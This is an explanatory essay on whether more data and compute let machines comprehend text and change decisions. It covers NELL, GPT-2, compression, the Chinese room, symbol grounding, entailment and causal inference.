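# Does abundant data and computing power make machines develop comprehension that transforms decision-making?

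## The forecast, its three steps and the words it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs find regularities in data instead of following rules that people wrote. For about twenty years, some researchers have forecast that machines with enough data and computing power would understand what they read and see, and that decisions would change as a result. They had in mind unlabelled data, which are text, images or records to which nobody has attached the right answers. Researchers call learning from such data unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, people supply the answers, for instance by marking thousands of emails as spam or not spam.

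*Artificial Intelligence Poised to Ride a New Wave*, a 2017 news feature in Communications of the ACM, quotes two leading figures making the forecast. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that if a machine is shown thousands of hours of video, "it will eventually figure out how the world works and how it's organized", though he added that nobody yet quite knew how to make this happen. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, gave the example "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too small". People know at once that "it" means the suitcase, and anyone translating the sentence into French has to know, because the French words for trophy and suitcase differ in gender. Hinton granted that neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units) handled such sentences badly, but he expected them to succeed "when they are big enough to hold a lot of real-world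 knowledge".

### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast combines three claims: more data and computing power improve a machine's predictions, better prediction leads to comprehension, and comprehension changes decisions. Any one can be false while the other two are true.

More data improve prediction only if the data contain relevant information. A record of every past lottery draw, for example, doesn't make the next draw easier to predict. If past data were equally unhelpful for most of the matters people decide about, the forecast would fail for those matters, even if good prediction always brought comprehension.

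Prediction can also improve without comprehension. A phone keyboard can suggest "birthday" after "happy" by counting how often one word follows another. Counting words in more text improves its suggestions, but nothing in the counts represents an actual birthday.

A machine could also comprehend something without changing any decisions. If a program understood a patient's entire file but the doctor choosing the treatment never read its summary, the treatment would stay the same. Spam filters and card-fraud detectors, meanwhile, have for years used narrow statistical patterns to decide which messages and payments to block, without comprehending them. A change in decisions is therefore poor evidence that a machine comprehends anything.

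If a machine does comprehend, unsupervised learning may not be the cause, because developers today also train their systems on human examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers.

### Machine reading, web data and NELL

Oren Etzioni, Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella, of the University of Washington, turned the hope into a research programme in 2006. They called it machine reading and defined it as the automatic, unsupervised understanding of text. *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* (2011), a set of lecture slides based on Etzioni's work, expresses the task as a formula in which a machine takes a body of text C and a set of background beliefs B and produces a new set of beliefs B′. The motive was the difficulty of supplying AI with enough knowledge. In his own slides, Etzioni argued that AI needs a massive amount of it and listed earlier attempts to gather it through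 the Cyc project, games and volunteers. He concluded that machines would have to acquire it automatically by reading the Web.

Most programs that extracted facts from text at the time learned from sentences that people had labelled by hand for each kind of fact. *Open Information Extraction from the Web*, a 2008 survey from the Washington group, notes that this work grows in proportion to the number of relations to be extracted. The group's KnowItAll program labelled its own examples instead. It collected candidates with general patterns such as "X is a Y", then used search engines to count how often each candidate appeared on the same pages as a phrase like "countries such as". This check accepted China and France as countries but rejected Garth Brooks, whom the program had picked up from the words "Garth Brooks is a country singer". Researchers call learning from labels derived from the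 data self-supervised learning, and the survey treats it as a form of unsupervised learning.

A later program from the group, TextRunner, no longer needed a person to name the relations in advance. From "Kafka, a writer born in Prague, wrote The Metamorphosis" it extracted the triple (Kafka, born in, Prague). It gathered more than 500 million triples from 120 million web pages, and in random samples over 75% were correct on average. A run on more than a billion pages raised both the share of triples that were correct and the share of available facts that the program found. But each triple was still three strings of characters, and an important sign that it was correct was how often it appeared on the Web.

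In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, recommended learning from data at this scale as a general policy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, they advised their colleagues to choose methods "that can use unsupervised learning on unlabeled data", because such data are so much more plentiful than labelled data. One of their examples was a corpus that Google had released in 2006, with counts for sequences of up to five words drawn from a trillion words of web text. They thought its size more than made up for its many spelling mistakes and broken sentences. Another example was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that fills a hole in a picture with pieces of other pictures. Its results were poor when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

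The article supports the claim that data improve prediction but gives little support to the claim that prediction brings comprehension. Halevy and his co-authors praised memorisation. The language models of the day were mostly huge tables of counts. The translation systems were mostly tables of stored phrases, and they used general rules only where these worked better than the stored phrases. The researchers wrote that how to interpret the content of the Web remained a scientific problem.

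Even the part about data drew objections at the time. Hull (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google*, agreed that waiting for annotated data is often futile, but wanted to add "often" to the claim that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. He noted that researchers mining the biomedical literature could mostly get only the abstracts, and that few scientists had anything like Google's search logs.

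The longest-running attempt at machine reading was NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University switched on in January 2010. In *Raising a Computer*, a talk with results up to November 2014, Mitchell called a computer that learns to read the Web a path toward "disruptive AI progress". The group gave NELL a list of categories (sport, athlete) and relations (which athlete plays which sport), about a dozen examples of each, and hundreds of millions of web pages. Every day the program had to extract more statements, which the group called beliefs, and get better at extracting them. Its training data was 99.9% unlabeled.

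A dozen examples are too few to define a category, so the design used thousands of learning tasks to check one another. One component classified a noun phrase by its spelling, another by the words around it, and another by its place in the layout of a page, and they were trained to agree. Other constraints linked the categories. For example, a beverage is a food and cannot be a city. A central component evaluated the proposals and updated the store of beliefs, on which the reading components were then retrained. NELL also inferred rules from the store. One rule, with a probability of 0.93, was that if an athlete plays for a team and the team plays a sport, then the athlete plays that sport.

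NELL's store held 90 million candidate beliefs by late 2014 and about 117 million by July 2017, of which only 3.81 million, roughly 3%, had high confidence. Accuracy varied by category. Among NELL's thousand most confident predictions in each category, well over 95% were right for rivers and body parts, but fewer than half were right for machine learning authors. Some errors reinforced themselves because NELL retrained on its own output. For example, it came to classify phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in a sports team, and had no easy way to undo the mistake. Agreement among its components could not expose a mistake they shared. People submitted 85,088 corrections over the first 802 rounds of learning, so the reading was never wholly unsupervised.

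Mitchell's own list of what NELL lacked included deep understanding of individual sentences, an understanding of time, and any grounding in data other than language. To illustrate the first, he compared "Mary caught the butterfly with the net" with "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots". Readers need to know about nets and butterflies, not just grammar, to tell whether the last phrase describes the catching or the butterfly. NELL learned from repetition across the Web, which a single sentence doesn't provide.

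### Next-word prediction and GPT-2

GPT-2, which the AI company OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. The model had no list of categories and no starting examples.

A language model can learn from the sentence "The key opened the door." A program first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts, each a word or part of one. Given "The key opened the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in GPT-2. The sentence itself contains the right answer, "door", so nobody has to label anything. If the model gives "door" a probability of 0.2, its penalty is the negative logarithm of that number,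 $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.69. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make "door" more probable in that place, and repeats this process at every position of every text.

The average penalty is the loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}),$$

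and researchers measure it on text that the model has not seen in training. Lower is better. Many papers report perplexity, which is $e^L$, so that log-perplexity is another name for loss. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, give an example that shows the scale. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage and requires a long stretch of context, the best earlier perplexity was 99.8 and GPT-2's was 8.6. Roughly speaking, the model's uncertainty shrank from a choice among a hundred equally likely words to a choice among nine. The loss fell from about 4.6 to about 2.2.

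Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a model. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of text it processes. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that give a model's loss as a function of its size, data and compute.

Developers call this self-supervised stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Later training, on human examples, human ratings or tasks with checkable answers, makes it reliably answer questions. The main form of later training in current models is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

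Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 as a base model, so their results show what pretraining can do by itself. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. Human judgement shaped the selection of pages, since some Reddit users had linked to them and others had voted them up, but nobody had marked right answers in them. Radford and colleagues argue that such a model can still learn to answer questions because web pages already contain people asking and answering, translating and summarising, and a model that predicts those passages well has to learn something of how to do the tasks.

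The researchers tested GPT-2's reading on CoQA, a set of documents with conversations about them. They gave it a document, the conversation so far and a marker that opens an answer, and GPT-2 continued the text. It scored 55 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answers. People score 89. Four baseline systems had trained on CoQA's more than 127,000 questions and answers. GPT-2 matched or beat three of them without using any of this training data, though a newer system that did use it was close to the human score.

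Copying explains little of this. About 15% of CoQA's news documents also appeared in GPT-2's training data, and the researchers estimated that this overlap raised its overall score by half a point to one point. The questions and answers could not have been in the training data, because CoQA came out after the researchers had stopped collecting links. Shortcuts are a more serious worry, because Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often answered a "who" question just by giving a name from the document. GPT-2 also chose correctly between two candidates for a pronoun in 70.7% of 273 sentences like those Hinton had discussed. People score 92% or more, and guessing would score about 50%.

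OpenAI expected such scores to rise with more compute and data, and in later models they did. GPT-2 showed that a model can gain some ability to answer questions about a text from next-word prediction alone.

### Comprehension, fluency, recall and experience

A score on a reading test does not define comprehension. Researchers at the company Elemental Cognition made this point in the position paper *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*. They observed that the usual tests pair passages with questions and judge a system by how many it answers correctly, and they proposed a more demanding standard. Burges (2013), in *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text*, had earlier suggested an operational definition, which ties the word to performance that an observer can check.

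The forecast works best with a two-part definition of comprehension. A system comprehends its data to the extent that its internal structure tracks what the data are about and supports right answers when the wording or the situation changes. In Hinton's sentence, for example, changing "small" to "large" makes "it" refer to the trophy instead of the suitcase. If a cello and a cupboard replace the trophy and the suitcase, the answer should still depend on their sizes. A system that represents sizes and containers in some form can use the same method to get every version right, while a system that has stored "suitcase" as the answer gets it wrong when "small" becomes "large".

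Researchers call the inner structure a world model when it represents some part of the world and how that part changes. A world model would include LeCun's examples of what babies learn by watching, which are that a hidden object is still there and that an object without support falls.

Right answers alone may not show that a system comprehends a subject, even though we usually accept them as enough from human readers. Any test is finite, and the system may have seen its questions, or similar ones, in training. Evidence about inner structure helps to distinguish comprehension from recall of training material. Some people will find this definition too weak, and whether it amounts to real understanding is disputed. It does allow for degrees of comprehension, which can vary by subject within a single system.

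Fluency is different from comprehension. OpenAI reported that GPT-2's samples could stay coherent for a page or more, but that the model sometimes wrote about fires happening under water. Recalling a memorised answer is different from both. When Radford and colleagues asked GPT-2 who wrote the book on the origin of species, it produced "Charles Darwin" with a probability of 83%, which it could have done from stored text alone. Asked which US state forms the western boundary of Montana, it produced "Montana". That is the right type of answer, but a state cannot form its own western boundary.

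Comprehension in this sense also does not imply conscious experience. A system could track the sizes of trophies and suitcases and answer every variant correctly, whether or not it is conscious.

### What would count as transforming decisions

A machine transforms decision-making, in the sense the forecast needs, if it changes who makes decisions, how good they are, how fast they are made or how many cases they cover. A fraud detector that blocks a payment without a clerk changes who decides. A program that reads every complaint a company receives, when staff could read only a sample, changes the number of cases. It is harder to show that decisions have improved, because that requires comparing their outcomes with those of the decisions people would have made without the machine. Faster decisions over more cases would still be a transformation even if they contained more mistakes.

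The Washington group made such a forecast in its 2008 survey, predicting that systems that gather facts from many pages and combine them into an overview would cut the time for complex tasks "from hours to minutes". Its examples were choosing a quiet, central hotel in Manhattan and assembling a geographically balanced conference committee. The group also sketched a fact checker that would underline a schoolchild's mistake about the capital of North Dakota and show the conflicting sources, leaving the child to decide.

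The survey's figures measure how well a program extracts opinions from text, which doesn't test the forecast about decisions. Opine, a program that mines reviews of hotels and electronics, extracted opinions with a precision of 79% and found 76% of those present. Testing the forecast would have required comparing how long people took to choose hotels with and without Opine, and how satisfied they were with their stays.

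## Theory: does learning to predict require comprehension?

GPT-2 could answer some questions about a text although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. One explanation is that good enough prediction requires a model to learn what the text is about. The argument has three premises. First, a model has to use more of the regularities in its data to lower its loss, and all of them to reach the lowest possible loss. Second, regularities in text reflect regularities in the world, because people write about things that exist and events that happen. Third, past some point, a compact model of those things predicts better than a store of remembered answers. If these premises are true, developers who keep lowering the loss will eventually get comprehension, even without aiming for it.

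### Stored sums and the rule for addition

The advantage of a compact model over stored answers is easiest to see in arithmetic. Suppose the training text contains sums of two five-digit numbers, such as 48213 + 20954 = 69167. If the numbers run from 00000 to 99999, there are ten billion such sums. At 18 bits per answer, a complete table would fill more than 22 gigabytes, while GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. The school method needs only a 200-entry table of how two digits and a carry combine, and an instruction to work from right to left.

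The rule also works on new sums. A million different examples would cover one in ten thousand of the possible sums, so a model that only stored them would have to guess at almost every new one. Since the loss counts only unseen text, a model that uses the rule would have a much lower loss.

But a model can also learn shortcuts that fall between memorizing the table and learning the rule. The last digit of an answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, which makes 100 cases to remember, and the leading digits follow roughly from the size of the numbers. A model with these two shortcuts would have a lower loss than a model without them, but most of its answers would still be wrong. Training pushes the model toward the real rule only when the shortcuts can't lower the loss any further, and we can't tell from the argument when that happens. Some subjects also have no rule to learn.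 For example, no short formula generates the capitals of the world's countries, so a model has to store them.

### Prediction as compression

Information theory gives an exact form to the idea that prediction favours compact models, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. Any program that predicts a text can also compress it without losing anything. The method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that actually comes next, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. In the paper's example, the model gives the first letter, A, a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.45. The next letter, I, narrows it to between 0.09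 and 0.36.

The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities. Specifying a number inside an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits. For a whole text, this is the loss, computed with logarithms to base 2 instead of base $e$, times the number of symbols. The word "door" takes one bit if its probability is 0.5 and 2.3 bits if it is 0.2. Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress its data.

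There is also a theoretical ideal, the Solomonoff predictor, which mixes the predictions of every possible program and gives a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Short programs count for most. For any data $x$ and any program $q$, the predictor's probability $S(x)$ satisfies

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q).$$

If a million-bit program captured the source of a text perfectly, the ideal (Solomonoff) predictor would need at most a million more bits than that program to encode the text, however long the text was. This supports the argument well in the limit. But no computer can run this predictor, and ordinary training minimizes the loss without regard to the model's size. Real models are under pressure to be compact mainly because their parameters are limited and because stored answers don't help with new text.

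Some philosophers connect compression with understanding. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) describes the view that to understand something is to have, instead of a long list of separate facts, a compact representation of its structure from which one can recover the details. Wei adds that the representation must keep enough information to support explanations.

Compression in practice is a weaker sign of comprehension. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. It also compressed pieces of photographs to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, which is designed for images, and speech recordings to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, which is designed for sound. (The paper's abstract gives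 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla.) These figures leave out the model itself, which occupies 140 gigabytes and, if counted, makes the compressed Wikipedia text about 140 times as large as the original.

A text model that halves the size of a photograph probably does so using numerical patterns it detects while processing the image, such as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness. It need not represent what the photograph shows. Gzip shrinks text to a third of its size by finding repeated strings, which doesn't require comprehension either. Since much compression, and therefore much prediction, is possible without comprehension, the argument that learning to predict requires it must rest on improvements in prediction beyond what these easy patterns allow.

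### Writers' beliefs and average loss

Text reflects the world only through the people who write it. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) formalizes this by treating the probability of a text as an average over all the states of belief its writer might be in. A model can learn to predict horoscopes well by learning what astrologers associate with Saturn, without learning anything about the planet. That could still count as comprehension of astrologers' beliefs, but a decision-maker usually wants to know which beliefs are true.

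The claim that the lowest loss requires every regularity does have a proof. If text comes from a source with probabilities $p$ and a model assigns probabilities $q$, the expected loss is

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the source, which no predictor can remove. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match exactly. Every real model has a loss above the entropy, and the average loss can then obscure how much the model has failed to learn.

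Suppose predicting one word in a million depends on the fact that two drugs interact dangerously. A model that has learned this fact gives the right word a probability of 99%, and a model that hasn't gives it 1%. Their losses on that word are 0.01 and 4.61, but averaged over a million words the difference is less than 0.000005. The second model can more than make up this difference by giving the right word a probability of 50.005% instead of 50% at one position in twenty. The two models would then have practically the same average loss, although only the first has learned about the interaction.

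Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen raise the same difficulty about very rare texts, such as a sentence followed by an exact repetition of itself. A model can badly misjudge the probability of these texts with almost no effect on its average loss. So a falling loss shows that a model is using more regularities, but not which ones, and decisions may matter most in the rare cases.

### Searle's Chinese room

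A more radical objection is that even a perfect predictor would understand nothing. The philosopher John Searle argued this long before language models, in reply to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, though the story doesn't say, and Schank's program could do the same.

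In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so running a program can never be enough for understanding. If he is right, more data and compute cannot by themselves produce comprehension, because his conclusion covers every program, including one that a machine learned for itself.

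The most common answer is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, may understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several responses to this. David Cole pointed out that people could ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", and the replies would not be Searle's. If the program creates understanding, that understanding belongs to someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against it. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that such a disembodied understanding could exist without affecting the man's awareness.

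Cole's reply seems to weaken Searle's argument considerably, because Searle's main evidence was that he himself understood no Chinese. But the reply doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

Other critics agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but think that a computer with cameras, wheels and arms could learn what a hamburger is, much as a child does. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts Searle's reply that sensors would supply "just more Chinese", because their signals would reach the program as more symbols.

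The two-part definition of comprehension, which requires inner structure and right answers, leads to a different conclusion about the room from Searle's. Searle assumes that the room gives right answers. If its rulebook were a gigantic list of replies, like the table of sums, the room would lack the inner structure. But a rulebook for unlimited conversation would more plausibly include a way to record whether the man in the story ate, and then the room would comprehend the story in this sense. Searle would answer that the definition leaves out what he means by understanding, which is knowing what the words are about, and better answers from the room could not settle that dispute.

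### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into a problem that an engineer might solve. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains it with Harnad's own example of someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition consists of more Chinese words, so the learner never connects a word to a thing in the world. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) puts it, the symbols in such a system have meaning only for the people who read them.

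Harnad aimed this argument at programs made of symbols and rules. He thought a system could avoid the problem by connecting some of its symbols to representations that are not symbols, such as copies of how things look or sound and detectors for the features that all members of a category share. He expected neural networks to help.

Not every word needs such a connection. A reader who already knows some words can learn others by looking them up, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) investigates how large that starting vocabulary has to be. A model trained only on text lacks even the starting vocabulary. Training it on images as well would give it some of what Harnad asked for, but not what Searle asked for.

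Piantadosi (2024) argues that meaning can arise inside a system of vectors or symbols. The argument uses Church encoding, a technique from logic that represents a thing by what it does to other expressions. The number three, for example, is the instruction to apply an operation three times. This instruction has no link to three apples, yet it behaves as three should in addition and multiplication. If much of what we mean by a word lies in its relations to other words, text can supply much of its meaning. Text would still not determine which objects in the world the network of words refers to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) agrees with Harnad on this point and treats text as ungrounded for the same reason that other symbols are.

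### The octopus and what text can teach

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of the problem for language models in 2020, as a thought experiment that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) retells. Two stranded people send each other messages. A hyper-intelligent octopus listens in, learns to predict what each will write and eventually impersonates one of them, although it has never seen any of the things on land that the messages mention.

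*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out the argument behind the story. The argument distinguishes form, the observable marks on the page, from meaning, the relation between those marks and what people intend to communicate with them. It concludes that language models cannot learn meaning because they learn from form alone. This follows if form contains too little information to recover meaning, a question that can be partly answered with mathematics.

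Bender and Koller also considered a machine trained on a great deal of computer code but never shown what any of it does when run. They doubted that it could learn to run the code correctly. Critics replied that programmers write tests. A file may contain the line "x = 3" and then a line asserting that x equals 3, and since programmers usually write assertions that hold, a reader could work out what the first line does. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examined how much a learner can learn from such assertions. Its imaginary learner has more information than any text could provide, because it can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context and always gets a true answer. To succeed, it must represent expressions in a way that always shows whether two of them are equal in any given context.

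They proved that the learner can succeed when an expression has the same value in every context. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position in the order. So "2 + 6" and "8" get the same number.

The learner is not guaranteed to succeed when values depend on context. The researchers constructed a family of programs that compare a number $n$ with a hidden number $M$ and print whether $n$ is smaller. Suppose the learner tries many values of $n$ and always finds that $n$ is smaller. $M$ may be infinite or just one more than the largest value tried. Both cases give the same answers so far but different answers for larger values of $n$, and no finite number of questions can rule out a finite $M$.

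This limit is real but narrow. A person restricted to the same questions would also fail. The standard allows no mistakes, and if $M$ has a known upper bound, the learner can find $M$ quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved nothing about natural language, though they expected it to be harder than code.

The 2022 paper by Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen reaches a more hopeful result about entailment, the relation in which one sentence cannot be true unless another is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Suppose first that speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. After saying $x$, they will then be exactly as likely to say $y$ as to repeat $x$ if and only if $x$ entails $y$. Real people don't talk like this, so the researchers also modelled speakers who try to be informative and brief and who gain nothing by saying what the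 listener already knows. For them, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{END})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{END})},$$

where END marks the end of a text. In words, $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself. All four quantities are probabilities of texts, so a model that predicted such speakers perfectly would contain the information about which sentences entail which, without anyone having labelled a single pair.

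The proof depends on assuming a perfect model and speakers who are never redundant. Applying the test to four-word sentences by counting how often sentences occur would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many. A model that generalises might need fewer, but in 2022 the researchers doubted that existing models estimated the probabilities of rare texts well enough.

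Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* The test detected entailment well above chance on several large collections of sentence pairs, but entailed sentences were more likely to follow, not less likely as the theory predicted. The team then checked books, news, reviews and other text and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them. Speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000, but people repeat themselves, in part to explain things.

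On the large collections, models that predicted text better generally scored better on the reversed test, which fits the idea that prediction brings some grasp of meaning. Word overlap might explain part of the effect, since a sentence often shares words with one that follows from it. Because entailment relates sentences to each other, the test leaves open Harnad's question of how any of them connect to the world.

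### Positions from 2021 to 2026

Researchers who know these arguments still disagree. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, thought that scepticism about future models might be premature. It was not obvious to them that such models could achieve understanding, but they knew of no definitive reason why they could not. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who surveyed the debate in 2023, set a demanding standard for understanding. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, they characterise it as causal knowledge about concepts, which are mental models of the self and of things outside it. Anyone who accepts this standard also faces the separate and serious problem of whether a system can learn causes just by observing.

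Several sceptics reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* grant that models have something useful. Yildirim and Paul call it instrumental knowledge, meaning statistical connections that allow good predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. Van Rooij and Guest call current AI systems "decoys" because psychologists may mistake success at a task for human-like thinking. Bender and her colleagues had earlier coined "stochastic parrot" to warn against inferring understanding from fluent language alone.

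Keller and Eisenmann think many sceptics make two mistakes. The first is to infer that a model trained on a simple objective must be simple inside. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The second is to treat thinking as all or nothing, so that failure on any task humans can do proves a system doesn't think. These replies remove objections to machine comprehension but don't establish it. To establish it, Keller and Eisenmann rely on studies of models' internals and behaviour.

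*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues against the strong claim that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, can ultimately explain everything a model does. It uses tasks resembling invented languages. If models keep moving in the direction that meaning predicts, it should become hard to explain their behavior by surface patterns alone. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models that reason at length gain information from their own output, unlike stochastic parrots, but still reason differently from people. *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (Masley, 2026) goes further and defends the claim in its title, but leaves aside whether models have any experience.

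*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives an account of understanding close to the two-part definition. On this account, a system understands a property of a thing if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect the model to the thing, and the model supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet these conditions but fall short of scientific understanding, because their internal models don't correspond to the symbols scientists use and do little to unify different phenomena. He calls this fractured understanding. One would expect it from training on average loss, which rewards a model for whatever regularities it finds and doesn't require them to fit together.

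Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask people to specify the system, the target and the relation before they argue. As Keller and Eisenmann describe the framework, a machine that succeeds on tests can have understanding on accounts based on ability but lack it on accounts that require a satisfactory internal model.

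## Theory: can good decisions be learned from observed data?

A model that predicts well can still be a poor guide to action, because predicting what will happen is different from predicting what would happen if somebody acted. Some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, need only a forecast, because carrying the umbrella won't change the weather. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know how the treatment would change the outcome.

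### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors gave a treatment mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1,000 | 720 (72%) |

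The treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. But treated patients recovered less often overall than untreated ones, because four in five treated patients were severely ill before treatment. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and call a factor like severity, which influences both the treatment and the outcome, a confounder.

If an insurer knows only that a patient at this hospital received the treatment, 58% is the best estimate of the patient's chance of recovery, and a model trained on the records should learn it. But using the same figures to decide whom to treat can lead to bad decisions. If the hospital took the bottom row as the effect of the treatment, it would stop giving the treatment, and overall recovery would fall from 65% to 60%, whereas treating everyone would raise it to 70%.

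If the hospital recorded severity, it can work this out from its own data. It weights the recovery rate of treated patients in each severity group by that group's share of all patients, which gives $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.7$. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.6. This works as long as there is no other confounder.

If nobody recorded severity, only the bottom row is left. A second hospital, where all patients are equally ill and the treatment does harm, could produce exactly the same row. The first hospital should treat everyone and the second should treat no one, but no analysis of the row can distinguish them. Data on more patients would make the estimate of the gap more precise without showing whether the treatment helps or harms. With 2,000 patients, the 14-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of about 2 points. With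 two million, the standard error would be less than a tenth of a point. Bail decisions raise a related difficulty, because a court can see whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if a judge released that person.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions of this kind into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. The first level concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as the chance of recovery among patients who received a treatment, $P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated})$. The second concerns what would happen if somebody intervened, written $P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treat}))$. The $do$ means that someone sets the treatment from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. In the hospital, the first probability is 58% and the second is 70%. The third level concerns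 what would have happened to patients under a different treatment, given what actually happened to them.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a harmful drug looks helpful. The drug saves the quarter of the population with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if no one did. The example also includes a third-level result, that about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment could measure this directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug.

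In the same work, Bareinboim and his co-authors prove a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels open. Exceptions exist, but a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one. The researchers add that a system that can represent only questions at one level cannot draw conclusions about a higher one, however much data or computing time it has. They place supervised and unsupervised learning at the first level, and reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives the results, at the second.

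A bigger neural network doesn't avoid the problem. Neural networks can fit practically any pattern, but *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) explains that many different networks fit the same observations equally well and predict different effects for the same intervention. Training on the observations alone therefore can't identify the right network.

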